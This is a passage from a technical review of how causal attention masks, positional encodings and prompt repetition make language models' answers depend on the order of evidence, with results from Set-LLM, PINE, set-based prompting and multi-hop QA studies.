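Training on reordered data can improve accuracy. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), models trained on logic problems with shuffled premises did better than models trained on the original order for the same number of steps. Accuracy varied by more than 10 per cent with the degree of reordering, and fully random shuffling worked best overall. However, the comparison doesn't measure how often a model's answer changes with the order of the premises.

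Xiang and colleagues measured sensitivity after fine-tuning, on classification and simple sequence tasks. Before fine-tuning, every model answered around half or more of the questions in two of their datasets correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others. A fine-tuning method designed to make models less sensitive to order lowered this proportion by about 19 percentage points on average, and adding a penalty for inconsistency lowered it further. Larger models were no less sensitive than smaller ones.

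Order dependence that survives fine-tuning need not come from the mask or the encoding, even though fine-tuning leaves both unchanged. Fine-tuning is brief compared with pretraining and may leave most of what the model learned there in place. The same problem limits Ok and Lee's finding that base and instruction-tuned models have almost equal gaps. The numerical model that Zhu and colleagues trained entirely on order-free data is better evidence of what a mask and a rotary encoding permit, and its predictions hardly changed with the order. These studies don't test whether the same training would work for language, where word order must still matter within each item.

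### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would train language models from scratch and vary all three factors in every combination. Some models would have a causal mask, and others would attend to the prompt in both directions. Position numbers would either run through the whole prompt or restart at each evidence item. The training text would present the items either in their natural order or in a new random order each time, keeping the word order within each item. All models would need at least two layers. They would also need similar accuracy, because a model that ignores the evidence would appear perfectly consistent across evidence orders.

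The test should include independent items, such as the results of coin tosses, and items that change each other's meaning, such as a reading and its unit. As a check on the setup, models with no mask and with position numbers that restart at each item should give the same answer in every order. Adding only the mask to those models would show the mask's effect, and adding only ordinary position numbers would show the encoding's effect. If shuffled training removed the order dependence in both cases, the architecture would make order dependence possible but the training data would determine whether it appears. If masked models still changed their answers on the interacting items after shuffled training, and models that read in both directions did not, the mask would be the better explanation for those items.

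A much easier first step would be to add a causal mask to Chlon and colleagues' four-layer model without positional encoding and measure how far the variance rises above rounding error.

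## Do models that read in both directions avoid the problem?

Bidirectional attention, in which every prompt token can attend to every other, solves only part of the problem. It gives the first evidence item the same access to the rest of the prompt as the last item has. But the items still have position numbers, so the answer can still depend on their order. In most experiments, order affects these models less than it affects decoder-only models, but it does still affect them. Guaranteeing the same answer for every order requires changing both the mask and the positions.

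### Which tokens can attend to which?

Three designs use bidirectional attention. An encoder-only model such as BERT applies it to the whole input and does not write a continuation. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 uses one stack of layers, the encoder, to read the prompt in both directions, and a second stack, the decoder, to write the answer from left to right while attending to the encoder's output. A prefix language model uses a single stack for both tasks.

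| Design | A prompt token can attend to | An output token can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | the whole input | (no separate output) |
| Encoder-decoder | the whole prompt | the whole prompt and earlier output |
| Prefix language model | the whole prompt | the whole prompt and earlier output |
| Decoder-only | itself and earlier prompt tokens | the whole prompt and earlier output |

For a prompt of $c$ tokens, the prefix mask is

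$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i, \ \text{or both } i \le c \text{ and } j \le c \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With this mask, the "40" in a sensor reading can attend to "Fahrenheit" whichever sentence comes first.

Even without a causal mask, the distance between each item and the answer position changes with the order. Suppose there are two evidence items, A with value 1 and B with value 0, and a positional encoding that halves an item's weight for each extra step of distance. If A comes first, it is two steps from the answer position and B is one step away, so their weights are ⅓ and ⅔ and the answer is ⅓. If B comes first, the weights are swapped and the answer is ⅔.

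### Documents that build on one another

Some questions need several documents in sequence. To name the mother of a film's director, a model may need one document that identifies the director and another that identifies the director's mother. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, studied 2,417 such questions from the MuSiQue dataset. Each question needs two to four documents, and the prompt contains up to 20. They put the relevant documents in the order of the reasoning (forward), in the reverse order (backward), or in the dataset's original order, which follows no pattern.

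Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, did better than larger decoder-only models that had no training on the task. With the original order, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 47.33 per cent of questions correctly and the 11-billion version 56.43 per cent. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored 37.07 per cent when it answered directly and 39.22 per cent with a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 8B with a chain of thought had the best score of the untuned decoder-only models, 44.60 per cent.

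Most of this gap probably comes from training. Fine-tuning on MuSiQue raised Qwen2.5 14B to 64.34 per cent with its causal mask still in place. Flan-T5's lead also depends on the dataset. On one part of a second dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 63.76 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.60 per cent when both answered directly. On another part, Llama led by 24.47 per cent to 13.69 per cent.

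Flan-T5 was also sensitive to document order. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 4.63 points higher with the documents in forward order than in backward order, and the 11-billion version scored 3.68 points higher. Of the five sizes tested, only the 0.8-billion version showed almost no difference. Bidirectional attention therefore does not prevent an effect of this size. It doesn't seem to cause the effect either, since T0pp, another encoder-decoder model built on T5, had no preference for forward order. Huang and colleagues attribute Flan-T5's preference to its training data.

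The untuned decoder-only models showed no consistent preference for either order, but the paper's description of them as invariant to order fits only their average accuracy. The researchers shuffled each question's documents 20 times and kept the answer from the shuffle in which Qwen2.5 7B attended most strongly to a single document. This raised accuracy from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent, which could not have happened if the model had given the same answers in every order.

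The most informative comparison, by Huang and colleagues, changes only the mask. They fine-tuned eight decoder-only models on 19,938 MuSiQue questions, once with the causal mask and once with a prefix mask. The last two columns of the table give the advantage of forward over backward order, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, causal | Accuracy, prefix | Forward advantage, causal | Forward advantage, prefix |
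|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.14% | 30.30% | 8.06 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.06% | 44.78% | 4.47 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.23% | 52.15% | 4.35 | 3.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.05% | 62.96% | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.34% | 64.88% | 2.68 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.06% | 40.85% | 3.73 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.57% | 59.60% | 3.69 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.51% | 65.48% | 3.35 | 2.61 |

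The prefix mask raised accuracy in every model, by 3.3 points on average, and cut the average forward advantage from 4.3 to 1.6 points. The same models then answered questions from 2WikiMultihopQA without further training. On the harder part of that dataset, Qwen2.5 7B had a forward advantage of 11.94 points with the causal mask and 4.84 with the prefix mask.

This is good evidence that the mask contributes to order dependence when documents build on one another. In forward order, the document about the director's mother can attend to the one that names the film's director. In backward order, a causal mask prevents this, while a prefix mask allows it in both orders. The training data can't explain the forward advantage, because the order of the relevant documents in training was almost uncorrelated with the order of the reasoning.

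The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute. In these prompts the question comes after the documents, so the prefix mask lets the documents attend to the question as well as to one another, and either could help. The test may also understate the effect of order, because the models often didn't need the whole chain, and the position of a document matters little if the model can do without it. Without the first document, the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with a prefix mask fell from 70.9 to 37.7 per cent on two-step questions, but only from 57.0 to 55.7 per cent on three-step ones. These figures cover questions whose first step the model could not answer from memory.

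### Worked examples in a different order

An earlier comparison by Xiang and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two kinds of model. They gave each model ten worked examples before a test question, and tried 20 orders of the examples. They then took the questions that the model answered correctly by majority vote across the orders, and measured the share that it got wrong in at least one order. The tasks were SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

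| Model | Parameters | Reads the prompt | Sometimes wrong, SST-5 | Sometimes wrong, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | in both directions | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | in both directions | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | in both directions | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama2-chat | 7 billion | left to right | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama2-chat | 13 billion | left to right | 58.4% | 19.5% |
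| Vicuna | 7 billion | left to right | 44.9% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | left to right | 54.1% | 18.3% |

The paper calls the first three prefix language models, although Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model.

The researchers did not match the models on size or training. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smallest bidirectional model was steadier than every decoder-only model, including those four times as large. Training is a more plausible alternative to the mask as an explanation. The Flan models were all trained on a large collection of instruction data that the others did not have, and a model trained on similar tasks depends less on the examples in its prompt.

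Low accuracy may also explain some of the consistency. Flan-T5-XXL was the most consistent model on SST-5, but its majority-vote accuracy was only 36.4 per cent, the lowest of all. On MMLU, it was almost as accurate as the larger Llama (53.0 and 53.2 per cent) but had only a little over half as many unstable answers. The comparison therefore supports a real difference in consistency between these models, but it can't show how much of that difference comes from the causal mask.

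### Building a guarantee into the model

With Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer aimed for a decoder-only model whose answer provably cannot depend on the order of a set of items. They converted existing models in four steps and fine-tuned the result:

1. Remove the ordinary position numbers by setting them all to zero.
2. Replace the causal mask with a prefix mask.
3. Add *set positions*, which number the tokens of every item from the same starting point.
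4. Add a *set mask*, which stops tokens in one item from attending to tokens in another item of the same set.

After the second step, the model's answer no longer depends on the order of the items, but the model also can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The third step restores word order within each item but leaves it unclear which words belong together. Suppose one prompt contains the items "hall switch up" and "landing switch down", and another contains "hall switch down" and "landing switch up". Both have the same words at the same set positions, so if all the words can attend to one another, the model can't distinguish the prompts. The set mask resolves the ambiguity by letting "up" attend to "hall" in the first prompt and to "landing" in the second.

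The proof of invariance follows the items through one attention layer. Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states, $A$ the attention weights and $W_V$ the matrix that produces the values. Let $P$ be the matrix that reorders the rows when the items change places. Set positions move with their tokens, and two tokens in different items remain in different items, so the new attention weights are $PAP^{\top}$. The layer's output is then

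$$(PAP^{\top})(PX)W_V = P(AXW_V),$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. The output contains the same hidden states as before in a different order. The answer position lies outside the set and does not move, so its hidden state is unchanged. The same argument applies at every later layer.

The intermediate steps also separate the effect of the mask from that of the positions. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, for each combination. They tested each version on four multiple-choice datasets, reordering the answer options. In each table cell, the first figure is average accuracy over the orders, and the second is the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order tested.

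| Mask | Positions | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal | ordinary | 84.1 / 76.8 | 55.2 / 23.7 | 78.3 / 69.6 | 74.8 / 63.0 |
| prefix | ordinary | 82.8 / 76.5 | 57.6 / 27.5 | 79.0 / 71.0 | 74.4 / 65.7 |
| causal | none | 74.4 / 63.6 | 35.7 / 14.8 | 68.5 / 57.3 | 63.2 / 48.6 |
| prefix | none | 74.5 / 74.5 | 32.1 / 32.1 | 49.1 / 49.1 | 51.0 / 51.0 |
| prefix | set | 81.2 / 81.2 | 51.3 / 51.3 | 77.3 / 77.3 | 71.2 / 71.2 |
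| set | set | 84.3 / 84.3 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 75.4 / 75.4 |

Replacing only the causal mask narrowed the gap between the two figures by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Removing only the positions left a gap of 11 to 21 points. The gap disappeared only when both were gone, so either source of order information was enough to keep the model sensitive to order. Pretraining with a causal mask and ordinary positions may still have influenced these results, and the items were answer options, not evidence.

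The guarantee did little harm to accuracy in these tests. After additional training on about 10,000 instruction examples, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than an ordinary fine-tuned model in 18 of 20 comparisons across five base models and the four datasets, and the larger of its two losses was half a point. Its biggest gain for Gemma 2B was on ARC-Challenge, from 56.3 to 65.0 per cent. A prefix mask with ordinary positions reached 61.3 per cent after the same training, so more than half of that gain didn't depend on invariance.

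An ordinary model can also give an order-free answer if we take a majority vote over all orders of the options. Set-LLM did better than the vote in 16 of the 20 comparisons and needed far less computation. On ARC-Challenge, with 24 orders per question, evaluating Gemma 2B took 365 seconds with Set-LLM and 8,621 seconds with the vote. However, Set-LLM needs 32-bit precision at evaluation to avoid rounding differences.

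The set mask has a serious drawback when the items are pieces of evidence, because no item can attend to another. In the sensor example, "40" can't attend to "Fahrenheit" in either order. The experiments used answer options, which seldom change one another's meaning, so they reveal little about how much accuracy would fall with documents or premises that do.

### Methods that need no retraining

*Set-based prompting*, described in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), applies a similar idea without changing the model's weights. It starts every item's position numbers at the same point and prevents the items from attending to one another. The causal mask still applies within each item. The answer is then provably independent of the items' order.

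On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of set-based prompting stayed within the range each model achieved with ordinary prompts in two opposite orders, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MMLU, the researchers ran all 24 orders of the answer options for some models. Set-based prompting scored within or above the middle half of the ordinary results for the Llama 2 models, but only matched the worst order for Llama 3. The researchers suggest that accuracy can fall because the model does less computation, because the items lose information about one another, and because the input is unlike anything in training. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) address the unfamiliar input by including set-based prompts in fine-tuning, and report significantly better accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

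McIlroy-Young and colleagues also changed the mask and the positions separately. Hiding the options from one another reduced the variation between orders much more than resetting the positions did, although the effect differed greatly between models. Chlon and colleagues had found a large effect from resetting the positions alone, but their examples each contributed separately to a prediction. Access between items may matter more for answer options, because choosing one involves comparing them. Whether the mask or the position encoding matters more seems to depend on the task and the model.

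*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that also provides a guarantee without retraining, but lets documents attend to one another in both directions instead of hiding them from one another. Because a trained decoder has learned to attend only to earlier positions, PINE treats each document as the last one when that document's tokens gather information. It orders the other documents by how strongly the current one attends to them when positional encoding is ignored, with the most relevant nearest. This order doesn't depend on the order in the prompt, so the answer doesn't either. The proof requires both the two-way attention mask and the reassigned positions.

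PINE did best on tasks that require comparison. In one test, models judged which of two responses to a reasoning problem was better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 78.9 per cent with the responses in random order and 87.6 per cent with PINE. The random-order score is puzzling because the same model scored 87.8 per cent when the better response was always first and 80.3 per cent when it was always second, so a random mixture should score about 84 per cent. The improvement over a typical order may therefore be closer to 3.5 points than to the reported 8.7.

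Letting the two responses attend to each other seems to matter in this task. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PINE scored 73.4 per cent, while an earlier method that blocks attention between the responses and gives them shared positions scored 56.5 per cent. PINE also raised the accuracy of two Qwen1.5 models on reordered arithmetic problems, by 12.6 and 5.3 per cent.

On questions about retrieved documents, PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than the average over ordinary orders when given 10 documents, but 2.0 points less accurate when given 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that its estimates of importance become less reliable when there are many documents. Their implementation took about twice as long as ordinary inference when judging two responses, and about eight times as long with 20 documents.

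### What removing the mask costs

Removing the causal mask from a trained decoder can destroy its output. In a presentation of *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2026), Pei, Huang and colleagues describe tests on LLaVA-7B, a model that takes images and text. They scored its answers on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. Removing the mask for text tokens lowered the score from 15.29 to 0.11. Removing it for image tokens raised the score slightly, to 15.55.

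The text result is a problem of adaptation, because the model's weights had never processed text tokens that could attend to later ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned eight decoders with a prefix mask, training only a small set of added weights, and all eight learned to use the mask. PINE avoids the collapse by keeping the causal mask within each document and numbering positions so that tokens still appear to attend only to earlier positions.

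A model trained with a prefix mask from the start would avoid the collapse but learn less from each text, because it would be trained to predict only the output part of each example.

There is also a cost each time the prompt grows. While a prefix language model writes an answer, the prompt stays fixed and the model can reuse its stored keys and values. If a user then adds another document or message, every earlier prompt token can attend to the new text, so the model has to compute all their hidden states again. Consider a conversation in which each of 20 turns adds 500 tokens to the prompt. A decoder-only model encodes each token once, 10,000 in total. A prefix language model that reads the whole prompt afresh each time encodes

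$$500\,(1+2+\cdots+20) = 105{,}000$$

tokens. It could save this work by keeping the hidden states of earlier turns as they were, but the evidence in those turns would then be unable to attend to anything that came later, as under a causal mask.

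## What does repeating the prompt change?

Prompt repetition gives early evidence more context without changing the model's mask, weights or positional encoding. The input contains the prompt twice, and the model answers after the second copy. Tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including evidence that comes later in the prompt. Repetition often raises accuracy when a model answers without reasoning first. It is less clear how much repetition reduces the effect of evidence order on the answer, because most experiments measure accuracy in a single order.

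### What the second copy can attend to

Suppose the prompt has $L$ tokens. The hidden states of the first copy are the same as without repetition, since no later token can alter them. In the second copy, the state of token $i$ is

$$h_{L+i} = F(\underbrace{x_1,\ldots,x_L}_{\text{first copy}},\ \underbrace{x_1,\ldots,x_i}_{\text{second copy so far}}).$$

Suppose the prompt "The sensor read 40. The sensor reports Fahrenheit." is given twice. The first "40" still cannot attend to "Fahrenheit", but the second "40" can attend to the first "Fahrenheit", so its hidden state can represent a cold day. The mask also applies within the second copy, so the second "40" cannot attend to the second "Fahrenheit". It can therefore attend to every word of the prompt, but for the words that come after "40", it can use only the first copy's hidden states, which were computed without access to any later text.

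In the two-layer toy model with A = 1 and B = 0, the answer from a single copy was 0.75 in one order and 0.25 in the other, a gap of 0.5. With two copies, the third token averages A, B and A, which gives ⅔.

| Prompt | States after layer one | Answer from the second copy only | Answer from both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 1, ½, ⅔, ½ | 7/12 | ⅔ |
| B, A, B, A | 0, ½, ⅓, ½ | 5/12 | ⅓ |
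| Gap between orders | | 1/6 | ⅓ |

If the answer position averages only the second copy, the gap falls from ½ to 1/6. If it averages both copies, the gap falls only to ⅓, because the first copy is as lopsided as before. With $k$ copies and an answer based on the last one alone, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{2(2k-1)},$$

so a third copy would reduce it to 1/10. It never reaches zero. A trained model learns how much to attend to each copy, so only experiments can show how large the reduction is in practice.

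### Embeddings, re-reading and recurrent models

One early use of repetition was to improve embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Springer and colleagues had found that averaging a decoder's hidden states works badly when sentences begin alike. To address this, they entered the sentence twice and used the states of the second copy, a method called echo embeddings. According to *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), these embeddings substantially outperform single-pass ones in search and similarity tasks.

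Repetition has an even clearer use in labelling individual words. In the sentence "Jordan borders Syria", a model that labels names as people or places would have to encode "Jordan" before reading "borders Syria", which shows that Jordan is a place. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) solves this by keeping the mask, duplicating the sentence and labelling the second copy. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) finds that each further copy improves such labelling, provided the model is fine-tuned to use the copies. Earlier studies had found no benefit beyond the second copy in tasks that need only one representation of the whole text.

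*Re-reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2023) applied repetition to reasoning before echo embeddings appeared. Xu and colleagues asked models to read a question again before writing a chain of thought, which improved performance. They argued that the second reading lets a masked model partly imitate one that reads in both directions.

Sagi Shaier's *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no gain from repeating only the question part of a prompt, according to the summary in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025). The two findings need not conflict. In an arithmetic word problem, the question contains all the evidence, so re-reading the question repeats the evidence too. When the evidence is in a separate passage, a second copy of the question placed after the passage does not change the passage's hidden states.

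Repetition can also help models that have no attention mask. A recurrent model compresses a text as it reads, and on a second reading its summary can already contain the question. *Just Read Twice* (Arora et al., 2024) proposed repeating the prompt for these models, along with a version that processes the prompt in both directions. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) instead copies sentences to later places in the training text, so that the model is trained to recall them, and does not change the user's prompt.

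### Gains when the model answers at once

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested whole-prompt repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones twice, once with the question first and once with the options first. This made 70 comparisons of a model with and without repetition. In every comparison, they asked the model not to reason.

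Repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none, using a 10 per cent significance level. If repetition had no effect, about seven comparisons would show a significant difference by chance, with losses as likely as gains. So the benefit is real for these models and tasks.

Repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question. This fits the mask explanation, because in an options-first prompt the model encodes the options without access to the question, whereas in the second copy it can use the question from the first. When the question comes first, the model can already use it to encode the options, so repetition adds less.

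The largest reported gain was on NameIndex, a task the researchers built to demonstrate the method. The model receives a list of 50 names and has to output the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 21.33 per cent with one copy of the prompt and 97.33 per cent with two. In the second copy, each name can attend to the question and to the whole first list. The gain shows that repetition helps the model read the list. But NameIndex doesn't test whether repetition makes answers depend less on the order of evidence, because the order of the names determines the right answer.

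Repetition did not lengthen the models' answers, and it increased the measured response time only for very long requests to the Claude models. However, it doubles the memory used for stored keys and values and increases the attention computation about fourfold.

### Repeating only part of the prompt

Widjaja and colleagues wanted most of the benefit of repetition without repeating the whole prompt. Their method, PartRep, keeps the original prompt and appends only the words hardest to predict from what precedes them. A small added network estimates this difficulty from the model's hidden states partway through processing. For one question about Wyoming farmers who hunted the hawks that ate their chickens, the appended list began "Wyoming were concerned some chickens prey grouped hunted".

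They compared PartRep with full repetition on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In a variant they call *echo eviction*, the model processes both copies, and the software deletes the first copy's stored keys and values before the model answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | One copy | Two copies | Two copies, first deleted | PartRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
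| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 90.1 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 76.6 | 85.5 |
| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 68.3 |

Full repetition raised accuracy on five benchmarks and lowered it on two. The half-point drop on MMLU-Pro could be noise, but the 2.2-point drop on MMLU probably isn't, since that test has about 14,000 questions. Gemma 4 E4B also lost 1.1 points on MMLU, while Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.7. So repetition can hurt some small models, even though Leviathan and colleagues found no losses in their larger ones. Widjaja and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt itself does some harm. In a separate test with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, full repetition left Qwen's accuracy unchanged at 72.3 per cent.

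Echo eviction, which deletes the first copy of the prompt, lowered the average score by 4.1 points, to below the score for a single copy. This happened even though every token in the second copy had access to the whole prompt when it was processed. The loss was greatest on GSM8K, where the model has to write out arithmetic, and very small on MedQA.

One reading is that the model uses both copies when it answers. If so, the toy model's gap of ⅓ may be a better guide than its gap of 1/6, which requires the answer position to ignore the first copy. But deletion itself may also be harmful. Another deletion method, which kept the tokens that attracted the most attention in either copy, did even worse, averaging 62.9 per cent. The researchers also ran both deletion methods with different software from the rest.

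PartRep recovered 1.4 of the 1.6 points that full repetition gained, even though the words it repeats no longer form sentences. Appending a short summary written by the model recovered 1.0 point. Much of the average gain on these benchmarks can therefore be achieved with a reminder of the important words just before the answer, without repeating the full prompt.

### Does the gap between orders shrink?

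Testing whether repetition reduces order dependence requires reordering the evidence both with and without repetition. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, using questions that need two to four documents. They first tested a single copy of only the relevant documents in every possible order, and identified the best and worst orders for each question by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In four open models, the F1 score differed by at least 10 points between the best and worst orders, and by up to 26 points when questions needed more steps. These figures show the widest spread, not the effect of a typical reordering, because they chose the best and worst orders separately for each question.

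The argument for repetition is that it makes a helpful order of the documents available somewhere in the prompt. Suppose a question requires documents 1, 2 and 3 in that order, but the prompt presents them as 3, 2, 1. With three copies, a reader moving from left to right can take document 1 from the first copy, 2 from the second and 3 from the third. In general, $k$ copies contain any $k$ documents in every possible order, if the reader skips the rest. The model may still not follow the helpful order, and two arrangements may still lead to different answers.

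The main experiment used five models, including GPT-4o-mini, and added irrelevant documents. The next table shows how one repetition changed the models' average F1 score.

| Dataset | Type of question | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | comparison: set two separate facts side by side | −1.3 | −4.0 to +5.1 |
| HotpotQA | bridge: use one document to interpret another | +5.7 | +4.0 to +8.7 |
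| 2WikiMultihopQA | comparison | +3.6 | +2.4 to +5.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | inference: derive a relation from two others | +5.9 | +4.1 to +8.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | compositional: follow a chain of facts | +9.5 | +5.5 to +12.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | bridge-comparison: follow chains, then compare | +15.3 | +1.5 to +30.3 |

Repeating the prompt helped most when one document changed the meaning of another, and less when the facts were independent, as expected if the causal mask causes the order effect. Comparing two birth dates requires little use of one document to interpret the other, unlike answering the earlier question about a director's mother.

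On MuSiQue, adding a third copy of the prompt raised the average score by 2.5 points on two-step questions and by 2.3 points on four-step ones. Document order can't explain the gain on two-step questions, because two copies already contain two documents in both orders. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than making the right order available.

Yu and colleagues then tested how repetition affects the gap between orders. They gave models five documents in all 120 orders, ranked the orders from worst to best for each question, and added copies of the documents. Worse orders gained more, while in Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini the orders near the best lost slightly. The gap narrowed and average performance rose.

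Part of this narrowing may be an artefact of the ranking. An order can rank last for a question partly because of a quirk of the exact prompt, and almost any change to the prompt would remove that quirk. The worst-ranked orders would then tend to improve and the best-ranked to decline, even if the change did not reduce order dependence. A control that added the same amount of irrelevant text would measure this effect.

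Another of their tests avoids the problem because it fixes the positions in advance. They kept the relevant documents together and moved them through the prompt two places at a time, from the start to position 18. With one copy, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did worst when the documents were in the middle. With two copies, the models' scores varied very little with position. This is good evidence that repetition can reduce sensitivity to where the evidence appears, at least in small models from 2024.

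The format of the second copy also mattered. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote it into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had repeated the documents. Putting it in the user's message instead raised Mistral-7B's score on compositional questions from 27.8 to 44.1, a bigger gain than the repetition had brought. The mask applies equally to both formats, so this difference must come from what the model learned about conversations in training.

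The second copy can also present the documents in a different order. Reversing them raised Llama's score on three of the four question types in 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with an identical copy. In the toy model, the sequences A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B give 7/12 and 5/12 when the answer position averages both copies. The gap between these values is half the gap left by ordinary repetition. Yu and colleagues didn't report whether reversing the second copy also made real models' answers more stable.

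### Is it the context, or more room to compute?

Repeating the prompt gives its tokens more context, but it also gives the model more tokens at which to compute before it answers. Repetition could also help by bringing evidence closer to the answer position, but only when part of the prompt is repeated, as with PartRep's list of words or a second copy of the answer options. When the whole prompt is repeated, each item in the second copy is as far from the end as it was in the original prompt, and the first copy is further away.

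Extra computation is harder to exclude as an explanation. Leviathan and colleagues padded the single prompt with full stops until it was as long as the repeated one, and accuracy did not improve. Length alone is therefore not enough, but the extra positions may still matter, because a model may be unable to use a row of full stops for computation.

*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such differences between fillers in models that take an image and a question. The researchers added a block of tokens that could attend to both, then made the model answer from only that block and a short cue. In four of the six models, a block of dots was almost useless. A block of spaces worked well in some of those four models, and a plain white image did in others. In each case, the block could help only by storing information from the original prompt.

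In ordinary use, inserting the white image between two copies of the question also raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's average on seven reasoning benchmarks. The average was 1.6 points higher than with question repetition alone and 1.1 points higher than with a second copy of the real image inserted instead. Compared with question repetition alone, the white image added 0.9 points for Gemma-3-12B and only 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Extra positions therefore explain part of the gain for some models.

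The same study compared ways of repeating an ordinary prompt, with the image before the question. The gains are averaged over three model families and 12 benchmarks.

| Order of the prompt | What the addition can attend to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| image, image, question | the first image | +0.4 |
| image, question, question | the image and the first question | +0.3 |
| image, question, image | the first image and the question | +0.5 |
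| image, question, image, question | everything before it | +0.8 |

A second image placed before the question can't attend to the question, yet it produced half of the full gain. Moving it after the question added only 0.1 points on average, although in the Qwen models the gain doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues report that further controls, including one with two images followed by two questions, confirm that the second image's access to the question contributes to the gain. That access accounts for only part of the improvement, however.

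Abhinandan and colleagues ran their own experiments with repeated images and questions and reached a different conclusion. They say their tests rule out both extra image tokens and extra computation as the cause. The two studies may disagree because they used different models. Abhinandan and colleagues ran their full set of tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, while a white image barely helped the older Qwen models in the other study.

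Models also need to be familiar with repeated prompts to benefit from them. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model trained on prompts with a single image, scored 48.46 with one copy of the image and question and 47.69 with two. After further training on repeated prompts, it scored 49.66 with two copies. The same further training with single-copy prompts produced a score of 49.01 with one copy. Lack of familiarity may help explain the losses in small text models, whose training probably included few repeated prompts.

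### Repetition in models that reason first

Repeating a text prompt loses most of its benefit when the model writes out its reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues counted five wins, one loss and 22 ties in 28 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three significant results. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt, so the model is already repeating them itself.

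Zhang and colleagues found the same in a text-only test of Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised the average score by 3.1 points when the model answered directly and by 0.7 points when it was allowed to reason. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini's average gain from one repetition fell from 4.6 to 0.6 points when the model used a chain of thought. Weaker models still had some large gains with a chain of thought, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 42.2 to 77.6 on the questions that combine chains with comparisons.

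Unlike with text, repeating the image and question helped Qwen2.5-VL-32B about as much with reasoning allowed (1.4 points) as with direct answers (1.3 points). Zhang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can restate a question but can't produce a new encoding of an image. The method also helped more recent commercial models on prompts that allowed reasoning, raising the average over 12 benchmarks from 70.9 to 72.6 for GPT-5.4 mini, from 84.1 to 85.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 68.3 to 69.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests used one standard order, so they measure accuracy and not order dependence.

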